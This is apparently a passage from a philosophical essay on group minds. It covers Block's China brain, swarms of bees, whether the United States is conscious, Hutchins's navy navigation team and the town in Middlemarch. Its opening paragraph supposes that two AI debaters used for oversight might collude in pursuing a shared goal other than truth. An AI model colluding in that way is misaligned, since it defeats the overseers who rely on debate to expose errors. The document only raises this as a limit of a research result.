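Ignoring what goes on inside a group is sometimes an advantage. One proposal for supervising advanced AI is to have two systems argue opposite sides of a question, so that each exposes the other's errors. This protection could fail if the two began to pursue a common goal other than the truth, whether or not they shared any thoughts. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could help to rule out such a goal. But the result they have proved would help only with debaters whose strategies are fixed, not with those that learn by arguing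 with each other.

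## Thought experiments on group consciousness and the unity of a mind

A group could pass the causal test for agency and still feel nothing, since the test measures only behaviour. Even in a single system, agency and consciousness can occur separately. A chess program pursues checkmate, but few people think it enjoys winning, while someone having a nightmare feels terror and does nothing. Huebner (2008), like Szanto, holds that a mind doesn't need consciousness, but he argues in *Distributing cognition* that collective consciousness is possible.

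Occam's razor also applies differently to consciousness. Rupert's argument is aimed at states that people posit to explain behaviour, and nobody came to believe in their own pain that way. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, points out that many philosophers think consciousness reduces to brain states, or explains nothing that something else couldn't, yet few of them conclude that people aren't conscious. So a complete explanation of a country's actions in terms of its citizens would not show that the country lacks feelings, nor would it give us any reason to think it has them. Because we can learn so little from behaviour, philosophers have relied on imaginary cases.

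### The nation of China

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Pain, for example, might be the state that injury normally causes and that in turn causes wincing and a wish for relief. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block tests a version in which a machine table lists all the roles. For each state and each input, the table gives the system's output and next state.

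Block imagines a body like yours on the outside, but with no brain. Two-way radios connect its nerves to the billion people of China, each of whom carries out one line of your machine table. Satellites display a letter that everybody can see. One person's entire job might be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the system would react to anything that happened to the body just as you would.

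If functionalism is true, this system has your mental states, including your pains. Block finds that hard to believe, and he takes his doubt as a reason to doubt functionalism. He uses the example to challenge a theory of mind, so it tells us little about the real China, whose people don't follow such a table.

One objection is that the system would be too slow to hold a conversation. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings whom we could understand only through time-lapse films, and that their slowness would be no reason to deny them minds. An objection about size is harder to dismiss. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number of people needed at 10^30,000,000 or more. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block can reply that the system only has to be possible in principle. But a billion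 people with radios would then be far too simple to be a copy of you. Even if we are right that such a group would feel nothing, we can't conclude anything from that about the system Block describes.

Block also admits that a brain, viewed as a lump of grey matter, seems no more likely than a crowd to have feelings. *The China Brain* (Block 1978), an excerpt from the same paper, gives two reasons for treating them differently. First, we know that we have brains and that we feel things, so we can dismiss the doubt about brains. Second, people designed the China system to imitate us, so the design explains its screams better than pain would. The first reason is less secure, because it assumes that we can give up the doubt about brains and keep the doubt about crowds. The second is good, though it only removes some evidence that the system is in pain.

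### The swarm of bees

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposes that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He adds the condition that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation that feeling pain requires. He says this condition is meant to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers", and he offers no other argument for it.

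*The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (Barnett, 2008) makes the example more vivid. A gigantic human figure marches towards us, destroying everything in its path, and turns out to be a swarm of bees. In deciding whether to fire missiles at it, we would count the suffering of each bee, but it would seem absurd to count the swarm's own suffering as well.

Putnam's condition is an anti-nesting principle, which rules out conscious things with conscious parts. Block notes that a flat ban would mean that pregnant women cannot feel pain. A more careful version would ban only conscious parts that are crucial to the organisation of the whole. Against this version, he imagines people smaller than electrons who build tiny spaceships and fly them in ways that imitate our elementary particles. You settle in their region of space, where the food and air are made of these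 ships, and after a few years your body consists mostly of them. Your nerves work exactly as before. Block thinks you would still feel pain, and it is hard to see why you wouldn't.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has a stricter rule. The theory holds that consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information, but when one such system contains another, its "exclusion postulate" says that only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. Suppose, with invented figures, that each voter's brain scores 100 for integrated information and that the electorate scores 99 in one election and 101 in a larger one. Only the voters would be conscious in the first election. In the larger one, the electorate would become conscious and every voter would lose consciousness, though they would all walk and talk as before. Schwitzgebel, who raises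 this problem, adds that a single mail-in ballot could make the difference. A defender could answer that no real election would come close to a brain's score, but the theory would still allow the result in principle.

Unlike Putnam, Tononi argues for his rule. Schwitzgebel reports that Tononi appeals to Occam's razor and to the apparent absurdity of a further consciousness emerging from two people's conversation. The second appeal is odd, since Tononi allows that a photodiode might have a tiny amount of consciousness. As for the razor, we don't call a hydrogen atom unnecessary just because we have already counted its proton and electron. Tononi and his colleagues also link the rule to the claim that each experience has definite borders. Even if that is true, the same piece of brain could help produce two experiences, each with definite borders.

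### Is the United States conscious?

Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist should accept that the United States is probably conscious, in addition to its citizens.

Schwitzgebel begins with two invented species. Supersquids keep most of their brain in a thousand detachable limbs, which exchange light signals as they roam the sea. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. No single insect understands Shakespeare, though antheads love his plays. Both species talk and behave much as we do, and supersquids also write about their dreams. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be prejudice to deny that they are conscious just because their parts are scattered or are themselves alive. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so they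 should accept that a scattered being no cleverer than a rabbit could be conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States is at least that clever.

Part of Schwitzgebel's case compares the number of connections in a brain with the amount of information people in the United States receive from each other. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and each eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If 1/300 of what these cells respond to counts as information from other people, the result is again 10^14. The match is less impressive than it looks, because much of what people see is furniture and buildings, which don't respond to being looked at the way one neuron responds to another. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious, so he adds that the country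 pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example when the Census Bureau counts the population.

The inference from clever aliens to dim ones is weaker than it seems. We credit supersquids with consciousness because they describe their experiences, and rabbits because their bodies and brains are much like ours. Schwitzgebel also imagines a scattered alien with a rabbit's intelligence, and we might accept that it is conscious because it resembles the talkative supersquids. Neither reason applies to the United States. It is not built like anything we already know to be conscious, and its officials issue statements about Iran but don't report what it is like to be the country.

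David Chalmers suggested another reply to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. Perhaps the country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people, and only slightly from how those people interact. If two little men inside an anthead's hump controlled it by talking to each other, we might well deny that the anthead had a consciousness of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit is conscious even though its visual system may do most of the processing needed to spot a snake and then pass on the result. This is a fair answer to a strict rule that no system is conscious if its abilities come mostly from its parts. But no part of the rabbit's visual system can do most of what the rabbit does, whereas a single diplomat can understand the whole official position on Iran.

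*How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (Kammerer, 2015) gives the most careful defence of an anti-nesting principle, which turns a similar thought into a rule. Roughly, if a large entity acts as though it were conscious only because smaller entities inside it have conscious thoughts about it, then it is not conscious. Antheads could still be conscious under this rule, since the insects know nothing about the anthead. The rule seems to exclude the United States, because officials and soldiers act on their thoughts about the country.

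Schwitzgebel (2016) replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* with a story about Leo, who manages a video feed from an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday Leo has never heard of the group. On Tuesday he learns about it and carries on as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and continues only because he thinks of what the group would lose. On Thursday he feels better. The feed never changes, but on one reading of Kammerer's rule the group stops consciously seeing the trench on Wednesday and starts again on Thursday. The rule also allows other groups of people to be conscious, provided their members don't need to think about the group. Schwitzgebel says this was his main point, and that he chose the United States only as the most plausible example.

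Kammerer supports the rule with a principle of simplicity, on which we should ascribe consciousness to something only when we can't explain its behaviour by the mental states of other subjects. Schwitzgebel objects, much as others have objected to Rupert, that a more general principle would threaten human consciousness too, because the activity of cells could explain what people do. Limiting the principle to explanations by mental states avoids this result, but the limit needs its own justification. Even if Kammerer can supply one, the principle gives us a better reason to withhold judgement about whether the United States is conscious than to deny that it is.

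Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given grounds for believing that the country is conscious, challenged materialists to find criteria that exclude it, or given a reason to distrust general theories of mind.

### Conscious beings without parts

Barnett thinks we react as we do to both the bees and the China system because we ordinarily conceive of a conscious being as simple, meaning that it has no parts. He asks us to imagine what it was like to be Descartes writing the *Meditations*, or Hobbes fleeing the English Civil War, but it seems absurd to ask what it was like to be the pair of them.

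Barnett changes the example to test other explanations. The world's population seems no better a candidate for consciousness than two philosophers, so the number of parts isn't the problem. A pair of carrots or of neurons seems no better, so the problem isn't that the parts are people. He then imagines shrinking Descartes and Hobbes and training them to do the work of the two halves of another man's brain, but the pair still seems to him incapable of feeling anything. Finally, he imagines goggles so powerful that a living human body looks like a galaxy of widely scattered particles. He says that the body, seen this way, seems no more likely to be conscious than a galaxy.

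A theory can say that subjects are simple in this sense without being a simple theory. The view that each person is a soul without parts makes subjects simple, but it adds a kind of thing to the world that materialists do without. Materialists believe that conscious beings have billions of parts, but Occam's razor could still favour their view because it requires fewer kinds of thing.

If Barnett is right, Block can't keep his doubt about the China system while dismissing the same doubt about brains. Both doubts come from the principle that conscious beings must be simple, that is, without parts. If that principle is true, brains are not conscious either, and if it is false, the doubt is no evidence against the China system. This seems a better reply to Block than the one about numbers. But it depends on the principle being the only source of the doubt, and Barnett's evidence for that is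 largely how the cases strike him. Other people may doubt that the China system has feelings because its makers built it to imitate someone, which has nothing to do with its having parts.

### How much intuitions can show

Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, compared participants in the United States and Hong Kong to see whether other people share the philosophers' intuitions. They concluded that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a group depends partly on culture. Schwitzgebel also found the research on popular opinion more equivocal than he had expected. Philosophers therefore can't assume that everyone finds the same things absurd as they do.

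It is less clear what people mean when they ascribe mental states to groups. In an experiment that Huebner describes in his dissertation, Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres showed people animations of shapes moving together in groups. Almost everyone described what the groups wanted or intended, for instance that the blue circles tried to stop the green triangles. Presumably nobody believed that the circles had a mind. Someone who agrees that a company is upset may likewise mean only that its managers are, so a survey of such sentences can't by itself show that people believe in group feelings, much less that groups have them.

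Intuitions are still useful for finding out what a concept allows, and anyone who defends a theory that conflicts with a widespread intuition should explain the conflict. Block points out that linguists rely on intuitions about sentences but sometimes overrule them. "The horse raced past the barn fell" sounds ungrammatical, but it is grammatical when read as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell." Linguists can overrule the intuition because they have a well-supported theory of grammar. We have no equally well-supported theory of consciousness for deciding which intuitions about crowds and swarms to trust.

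### What makes a mind one mind

Whether a group could be a single mind also depends on what makes any mind single. Philosophers have proposed at least four answers, which give different results for people whose brains have been partly divided by surgery and for teams whose members work closely together.

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In experiments, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others briefly showed such patients a word on the left side of their view, so that only the right half of the brain received it. The patient would typically say they had seen nothing, while their left hand picked out the object the word named. Outside the laboratory, these patients mostly behave like anyone else. The team can be imagined as a string quartet whose members have played together for twenty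 years and adjust to one another's timing within a fraction of a second.

| What makes a mind one | Split-brain patient | String quartet |
|---|---|---|
| A single rational point of view | One in daily life, doubtful in the experiment | One at most about music, if the players decide things as a group |
| An integrated cognitive architecture | One, with weakened connections | Four |
| Dense mutual interaction | Less unified than before surgery | One while playing |
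| Unified experience | Disputed | Four, as far as anyone can tell |

Carol Rovane and Szanto give the first answer, that a mind is unified if it brings its beliefs and goals together and tries to resolve conflicts between them. A patient who makes plans and keeps promises does this, even if the experiment briefly stops one half of the brain from using what the other half knows. The quartet does it only if the players treat some questions, such as what to perform next season, as ones for the quartet to settle consistently. Szanto thinks his account, with some amendments, could cover even two people painting a house together, so he could probably accept the quartet as well.

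Rupert's criterion of a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms counts against the quartet being a single mind. The players' abilities work together in rehearsals and concerts, but each player uses most of those abilities alone for the rest of the day. By contrast, the two halves of the patient's brain still share a brainstem and a body, and in ordinary life they cooperate in nearly everything the patient does.

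Orestis Palermos thinks that if the members of a group continuously affect one another, so that nobody can separate their contributions, we should count them as a single cognitive system. The quartet meets this standard during a performance, but perhaps not during the interval. In the experiment, the two halves of the patient's brain may exchange less information about the word than two violinists exchange about a musical phrase. If interaction were all that mattered, the quartet could for a moment be more of a single mind than the patient. That is hard to accept as a claim about whole minds, though it may be right about the particular task.

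On the fourth view, a mind is single if its experiences occur together, as when someone sees a bow move and hears the note in one experience. Sperry thought that split-brain patients had two separate streams of consciousness. Yair Pinto and colleagues disagreed in 2017, after testing two patients. Both could report, in words or with either hand, where a shape appeared anywhere in their visual field. They couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides of it, however, and Pinto and colleagues interpreted the results as divided perception within an undivided consciousness. The quartet raises no similar dispute, because each player can describe the concert and nobody reports a fifth experience of it.

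Which criterion matters depends on why we ask. A concert promoter who wants the quartet to keep an agreement needs to know whether it can hold to a decision as a group. Someone who wonders whether the quartet itself suffers when a concert goes badly is asking about experience, and could know everything about the players' decisions, abilities and timing and still not know whether it suffers.

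## Case studies of a ship's navigation team and a fictional town

Researchers have also studied real teams whose members depend on one another as closely as the players in the imaginary string quartet. The best-known study grew out of a different project, for which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship in November 1980 to find out what its steam engine operators knew. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he spent most of one day on the bridge while the ship came in from the Pacific and down Puget Sound to Seattle. He was a navigator himself, and in *Navigating US Navy Ships* he describes going to sea on a series of ships to see how their crews navigated. His unit of analysis was the whole team rather than the mind of any one navigator.

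### How the team finds the ship's position

Close to land, a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. The geometry is simple. If a lighthouse lies due east of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on a line running due west from the lighthouse. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. The team adds a third line as a check. One round, called a fix, goes like this:

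1. The recorder, who stands on the bridge, tells two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, when to sight the landmarks.
2. Each bearing taker finds a landmark through an alidade, a sighting device mounted over a compass scale, and reads off its bearing, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north. The ship's gyrocompass keeps the scale lined up with true north.
3. The bearing takers report the numbers over an intercom. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
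4. The plotter sets each number on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, and draws the line on the chart.
5. The plotter marks the position and projects the ship's course forward to the next fix, which helps the team choose its next landmarks.

The three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at one point, and the smaller the triangle, the more the plotter can trust the fix. If a bearing taker is off by one degree on a landmark two nautical miles away, the line shifts by about 70 yards. The plotter can tell from a large triangle that something is wrong, but not which bearing is off.

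The bearing takers and the plotter don't need to see both the shore and the chart, because the team passes each bearing along in a series of forms. It starts as a number on a scale, then is spoken aloud, written in a log, set as an angle on the hoey and finally drawn as a pencil line. Hutchins regards these changes of medium as the computation, much of which happens outside anyone's head.

The tools and routines also change what each person has to be good at. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship making one knot covers about 100 yards in three minutes. If the plotter measures 1,000 yards between two fixes taken three minutes apart, he drops two zeros to get a speed of 10 knots. Someone who timed him without knowing this rule might think he was gifted at arithmetic. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins's general conclusion is that such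 systems have cognitive properties that differ from those of the people in them.

The case clearly shows distributed cognition. It is harder to say whether it also shows group cognition, because the steps listed above involve only people and equipment, and they already explain how the team gets its answer. Rupert can treat the log as one of the physical things that individuals write on and read, as he did with Microsoft's documents, rather than as the team's memory.

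It is also unclear where the team ends. In a thread called *The Technology of Team Navigation* on the mariners' forum gCaptain, someone who saw Navy crews do this work between 1972 and 1987 calls Hutchins's account accurate and adds that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time, to compare results and to take over if visibility dropped. If the bridge team is one thinker, the ship may have had two thinkers, or one that included both teams and checked its own work.

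### A division of labour that nobody designed

Hutchins was aboard one ship, which he calls the *Palau*, when its steam plant failed as it entered San Diego harbour. The crew had to let the ship coast and bring it to anchor. The gyrocompass had failed as well, so the alidades no longer gave directions from north. The bearing takers could report only relative bearings, measured from the ship's bow. Before the plotter could draw a line, somebody had to work out this sum:

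true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north at that place. The team had to do this for every landmark while the ship was moving.

Calculating the true bearings of three landmarks for a fix can take nine additions or five. Suppose, with invented figures, that the compass reads 40°, the deviation is 2°, the variation is 14°, and the landmarks have relative bearings of 100°, 190° and 275°. Working out each true bearing from scratch takes three additions, or nine for the fix. But the first three numbers are the same for every landmark, and their sum is the ship's true heading, 56°. Working out the heading first takes two additions, and adding each relative bearing to it takes three more,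 for a total of five. Both methods give true bearings of 156°, 246° and 331°.

At first, the recorder and the plotter did the additions in different orders and split them up differently from one landmark to the next. Eventually they settled on the short way, calculating the true heading first, with a stable division of the work between them. Hutchins found that the crew had thought consciously about some parts of their response, but not about who would do which part of the sum. Each man had adjusted to what seemed to be his own immediate task. If a colleague hands you a half-finished sum, the easiest thing is to add what is missing, and he may then expect you to do the same next time.

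Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. This could mean that the team arrived at a good arrangement before anyone had described it, which is surprising and seems to be true. People use "discovered" in this sense when they say that evolution discovered the eye, without implying that evolution recognised anything. "Discovered" can also mean "recognised", but nothing in the episode shows that the team recognised its arrangement as a good one while its members did not.

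Hutchins's explanation is also at the level of individuals, since it describes how each man responded to what the other had just done. It is still a good reason to reject the cruder individualist view that a group can be well organised only if someone planned it. The bridge passes the part of Huebner's test that the Manhattan Project failed, because no powerful person set up this arrangement to serve his own goals. But it may fail another part, because the arrangement seems to have "bubbled up" from simple adjustments.

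Later, with a grant from the Santa Fe Institute, Hutchins digitised his videos to study how the team copes with disturbances. His main hypothesis in *Robust Embodied Navigation* is that the team adapts well partly because of how the navigators use their bodies as they work. If he is right, a list of each man's beliefs would not be enough to explain what the team did. An individualist would also have to describe how the men stood, moved and pointed, but these are still things that individuals do.

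### When more communication makes a group more biased

Hutchins discusses a collision that shows how dangerous it can be when a crew does not share information. One night in 1978, in Chesapeake Bay, the captain of the Coast Guard cutter *Cuyahoga* saw two lights on a vessel ahead and took it for a small boat going the same way. His mate saw three lights and correctly judged that it was a ship coming towards them. The mate assumed the captain knew this, and the captain turned across the ship's path.

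Hutchins used a computer simulation to show that more communication does not always help a group. Each member of his simulated groups is a small network whose units stand for hypotheses about a situation. Units strengthen each other if their hypotheses fit together and weaken each other if their hypotheses conflict. A network therefore tends to settle on one coherent interpretation and then to resist evidence against it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

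Hutchins could vary the networks' initial leanings, the evidence that reached them, and which networks communicated, how strongly and at what stage. Networks that did not communicate often settled on different interpretations. Networks that influenced one another strongly from the start tended to settle quickly on a shared interpretation close to where most of them had begun, and evidence then had little effect. The group could be more biased than any of its members would have been alone.

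A much simpler invented model shows how this can happen. Five officers must decide whether a ship is coming towards them or going away, and it is coming towards them. Each officer's view counts as +1 for "towards" and −1 for "away". In each round, every officer doubles their current view and adds the strength of the evidence they can see. If the officers are talking, each also adds the number of other officers who say "towards" minus the number who say "away". Each officer then decides on "towards" if their total is positive and "away" if it is negative.

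| Officers | Starting view | Evidence for "towards" | Total without talking | Total with talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with a clear view | Away | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Two with a poor view | Away | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| One with a poor view | Towards | 1 | +3 | −1 |

If the five officers don't talk, three reach the right answer, so a majority vote would be correct. If they talk from the start, all five are wrong, including the one who was right at first. They also get stuck, because an officer who hears four colleagues disagree with the evidence changes their mind only when it is stronger than 6, compared with 2 for an officer working alone. Each officer still gives their own view the same weight, so none has become more stubborn. If they instead look in silence for one round and then start talking, the three who are right persuade the other two.

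A group's bias can therefore differ from the biases of its members. It is not an aggregative property, because it depends on who talks to whom and when. A navy that tested its officers one at a time could badly misjudge how its crews would do. But the table and a simulation of networks both explain the group's mistake officer by officer, without adding a group opinion to the five individual ones. The simulation also leaves out people's ability to notice that four colleagues are only repeating one another and discount what they say. Only experiments on real groups can show how often people do this.

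### Intermental thought in novels

The literary scholar Alan Palmer thinks critics have made a mistake like the navy's by studying characters one at a time. In *Fictional Minds* (2004) and *Social Minds in the Novel* (2010), he argues that characters in novels do much of their thinking in groups. *Shared Experience* (Alders, 2013), a review of the second book, explains Palmer's terms. Intramental thought is individual and private, while intermental thought is shared or collective. The people who engage in intermental thought together make up an intermental unit.

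Palmer arranges the cases on a rough scale. It runs from intermental encounters, such as a conversation, through small units, such as couples and families, and medium-sized units, such as groups of colleagues, to large units, such as towns. The last step is intermental minds, which are units that think together so well and for so long that he is willing to call them minds. Palmer says the scale is much too simple for the variety in novels. Another problem is that the last step depends on how well and how long a unit thinks together rather than on its size. An old married couple might qualify as an intermental mind while a city did not, and a reader could accept all the other steps and reject this one.

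Palmer also recommends looking at characters' minds from the outside. This externalist perspective stresses what is public and shows in behaviour, such as a look or a gesture, whereas an internalist perspective stresses what is private and introspective. He thinks we see social minds from the externalist perspective.

Alders tries the approach on a story that Palmer doesn't discuss, Stephen Crane's "The Open Boat" (1897), about four men in a small boat after a shipwreck. It begins, "None of them knew the color of the sky." Alders takes the men to be ignorant of this as part of an intermental unit, because all four are watching the waves. The sentence does show that the narrator is treating the men together, but taken literally it says only that each man did not know the colour of the sky, which could be true even if the four did not form a unit of any kind.

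### The town of Middlemarch

Palmer's main example is the town in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* (1871–72), set in the English provinces around 1830. Lydgate, a young doctor, has arrived with plans to reform medicine and make discoveries. The townspeople know little about his past, and the narrator remarks that both young women and grey-bearded men were quick to guess how a newcomer might serve their purposes. The chapter ends: "Middlemarch, in fact, counted on swallowing Lydgate and assimilating him very comfortably."

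The sentence attributes an expectation and something like a plan to the town, while the one before it attributes many smaller plans to the residents. A young woman might hope to marry Lydgate, and an older man might hope for an ally in local politics. None of them needs to have thought about assimilating him. If they all succeeded, though, he would have a wife, debts and friends in the town, and his plans for reform would probably fail. "Assimilating" therefore describes the combined effect of their separate hopes well, and a reader learns more from it than from a list of those hopes.

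This supports Palmer's view that the novel is about the town as well as its residents. It gives weaker support to the idea that the town thinks, because the narrator explains the town's expectation in terms of the residents' purposes. The verb "swallowing" is also figurative, which is a reason not to take the rest of the sentence too literally.

A later episode supports Palmer's argument better. A man who has been blackmailing the banker Bulstrode dies at a house Bulstrode owns. Lydgate was the man's doctor, and Bulstrode has just lent him a large sum. A horse dealer knows what the dead man said about Bulstrode's past, a draper knows about the funeral, and a lawyer makes enquiries. Others have noticed that Lydgate can suddenly pay his debts. As they talk, the town comes to believe that Bulstrode bribed Lydgate, although Lydgate took the loan in good faith.

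The town's gossips pool their information and reach a conclusion that none of them could have reached from what they knew at first, much as the navigators combine bearings from both sides of the ship into a fix. But the gossips have no check like the third bearing, which the navigators take to test the other two. The narrator remarks that the gossips' guesses soon grew more confident than knowledge would have been, which is close to what happened when Hutchins's networks communicated too strongly. Still, once the story has spread, each resident can believe it individually. Adding a belief held by the town itself would explain nothing more about how the residents treat Lydgate.

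### The dispute in *Style*

In 2011 the journal *Style* published an essay by Palmer setting out his theory, with responses from 25 scholars of narrative. Two of the responses discuss whether the town's mind is really a mind, and neither uses Occam's razor.

Jahn (2011), in *Mind = Mind + Social Mind?*, comes closest to invoking Occam's razor, though the rule he cites is opposed to it. He calls Palmer's analysis of Middlemarch brilliant but objects to the claim that the town "literally and not just metaphorically has a mind of its own". He compares this to a sports commentator saying that a team will quite literally play out of their skins. Jahn argues that a social mind is a collection of minds, which can be called a mind only metaphorically, and that Palmer should keep his existing term, "intermental unit". In support, he cites what he calls an "anti-razor", a rule he attributes to logicians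 that forbids using one term where two are needed.

An objection from Occam's razor would be that Palmer believes in too many things. Jahn objects instead that Palmer uses "mind" for both people and towns when he needs two separate words. This resembles Rupert's point that "belief" might cover two different things, as "jade" does. Palmer would have to answer the first objection by showing that the town's mind explains something, and Jahn's by showing that the town is enough like a person for one word to fit both.

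Palmer's essay mostly rejects the metaphorical reading. In Jahn's quotation, Palmer denies that he is speaking of the town's mind metaphorically, and says that social and private minds are similar in some ways and different in others. Jahn rightly replies that the same is true of the two things compared in any metaphor. Palmer would have done better to say which similarities matter. He might have argued, for instance, that the town's opinion of Lydgate guides how people treat him and that the town revises it when new facts come out. Jahn suggests an easier solution, which is to stipulate a wider meaning for "mind". The claim about Middlemarch would then be true, but we would learn nothing new about towns.

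Jahn also thinks that Palmer shifts between two senses of "share". He imagines two airline passengers who notice a third behaving suspiciously. They exchange a look, and each assumes that the other fears the same thing. They share a fear in the sense that each has one, as two people may share a birthday. To share an apple, by contrast, is to divide a single thing, and Jahn suspects that Palmer's talk of shared thought relies on this second sense. The difference matters because a single fear divided between the passengers would need something larger to have it, whereas two similar fears need only two minds.

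The example also shows how fragile such a unit can be. For all the first passenger knows, the person in the next seat may be an accomplice or a security guard pretending to be a passenger. Jahn therefore objects when Palmer says that we often *know* what others are thinking, and prefers to say that we construct an account of it. Palmer could concede this without losing much. The recorder on the *Palau* did not need to be certain what the plotter would do next, and people can coordinate as long as their accounts of one another's thoughts are usually right.

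The philosopher Daniel Hutto accepts that a social mind would have to be more than several people who think alike, even in perfect synchrony. The best candidates in Hutto's *Understanding Fictional Minds without Theory of Mind!* are couples who rely on each other to complete a train of thought. He doubts that this is common unless one counts ordinary conversations, which he thinks would be a stretch. He also points out that Middlemarch, as Palmer describes it, isn't such a case, and that Palmer stresses how the town sets standards for its residents. Hutto suggests that the town may be better described as a "cognitive niche", an environment that reliably shapes the minds of those who live in it.

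This objection is the more useful of the two because it offers another explanation of what the town does. Lydgate meets the same expectations in every drawing room, and they gradually change what he wants. Local customs could do that without having any thoughts, just as a cold climate makes people dress warmly. The niche explains less about the gossip, in which the residents combine what each of them knows into a new belief. Hutto would also need to describe their conversations to explain that, but he still wouldn't need to suppose that the town thinks.

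### The ship and the town as evidence

Hutchins and Palmer both show that it is natural to describe a group as thinking, and that such descriptions can explain a lot quickly. An admiral who asks why the *Palau* didn't run aground wants to hear that the team kept track of the ship's position, and would be impatient with a transcript. Hutchins did record who said what, though, so anyone who doubts his account of the team can check it against the men's own words and actions.

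A sentence about what the town of Middlemarch counted on may have no complete translation into sentences about its people. Eliot names only some of the residents and describes the thoughts of fewer still, so no further facts settle which of the others hoped to make use of Lydgate. This gap exists only because a novel has to leave things out, so it doesn't refute opponents of group minds, who say that such a translation always exists. Eliot also never says how many teeth Lydgate has, but no reader concludes that he has no definite number. Readers likewise assume that the town is full of people with thoughts of their own, as a real town would be.

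A narrator also has an authority that Hutchins lacked. Jahn lists all-knowing narrators, along with God and a science fiction character who operates a thought-reading machine, among the few who can know other minds as no real person can. If the narrator of a fantasy novel says that a hive of ten thousand creatures has a single consciousness, then in that story it does, and Occam's razor gives readers no reason to doubt it. Hutchins could not make his navigation team a mind by saying so. He had to argue from what he saw, and other people can explain the same observations differently.

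Fiction is therefore poor evidence that real groups have minds. As Hutto reports it, Palmer's own argument is that social minds exist in stories because they exist in real life. That argument needs real examples, which a town in a novel can't supply. *Middlemarch* is better evidence about its readers, who easily understand what it means for a town to count on swallowing a doctor.

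## Experiments on group memory and group problem solving

An experimenter can give the same task to a group and to people working alone and then compare the results, which neither Hutchins nor a reader of *Middlemarch* could do. Theiner and colleagues base their case for group cognition on such research. Their examples include the colouring experiment, a number-guessing game and studies of people who divide up what they have to remember. They apply the same principle of parity to each example, that what counts as cognition in one head should also count in a group.

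They also require that group cognition depend on how the group is organised, that the members play different roles, and that describing the group as a thinker help to explain what it does. They call someone who rules out group cognition in advance a "demergentist", and they say that such a person should explain why cognition would be limited to individuals.

### Four tests for a mere sum

The requirement about organisation comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt. According to Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, most scientists regard a property of a system as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, even when they can explain it completely. The opposite is an aggregative property, such as weight. An online summary, *Wimsatt's framework*, lists four conditions that an aggregative property must meet:

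1. It stays the same when parts trade places or when similar parts replace them.
2. It changes only in amount when the system gains or loses parts.
3. It stays the same when someone divides the system into smaller groups and puts them back together.
4. Each part makes its own contribution, and the parts neither boost nor hinder one another.

If four people privately guess that a jar holds 80, 100, 120 and 140 sweets, their average guess is 110. By comparison, four people might build a radio together, where one knows how to wire it and another knows how to solder.

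| Test | Average of the guesses | Team building a radio |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Two people trade seats and the average is still 110 | The wirer and the solderer trade jobs and the radio may not work |
| Size | A fifth guess of 160 moves the average to 120 | Without the wirer there is no radio, not three-quarters of one |
| Regrouping | Two pairs average 90 and 130, and these average 110 | Two pairs working apart don't build half a radio each |
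| Linearity | Raising any guess by 4 raises the average by 1 | Good soldering is worth little if the wiring is wrong |

The average of the guesses passes the test, but the team fails it. If the jar holds 112 sweets, the average is off by 2, while the best individual guess is off by 8. So a group can be more accurate than every one of its members through a property that is just the average of their guesses.

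The result changes if we ask about the group's accuracy and count only the size of each person's error. The four people miss by 32, 12, 8 and 28, two of them too low and two too high, so their errors nearly cancel out. If all four had missed by the same amounts but guessed too low, the average would have been off by 20. Replacing the four with people who are just as accurate individually can therefore make the group much less accurate, so the group's accuracy fails the swapping test. Wimsatt warns in a later paper that calling a property aggregative is often "highly conditional and qualified", and that his criteria may not be completely independent.

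Many things that nobody would call minds also fail these tests. Ludwig mentions waves in water, an orchestra and two people working a two-man saw. The tests can show that a group's success is more than the sum of its members' contributions, but not that the group is thinking.

### Many agents of one outcome

Ludwig's wider reply begins with grammar. "We lifted a piano" can mean that each of us lifted one, perhaps on different days, or that we lifted one together. He writes the two meanings like this, where ∃*e* means "there is an event *e*":

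Separately: (each *x* of us)(∃*e*)(agent(*e*, *x*) and lifting(*e*, a piano))

Together: (∃*e*)(each *x* of us)(agent(*e*, *x*) and lifting(*e*, a piano))

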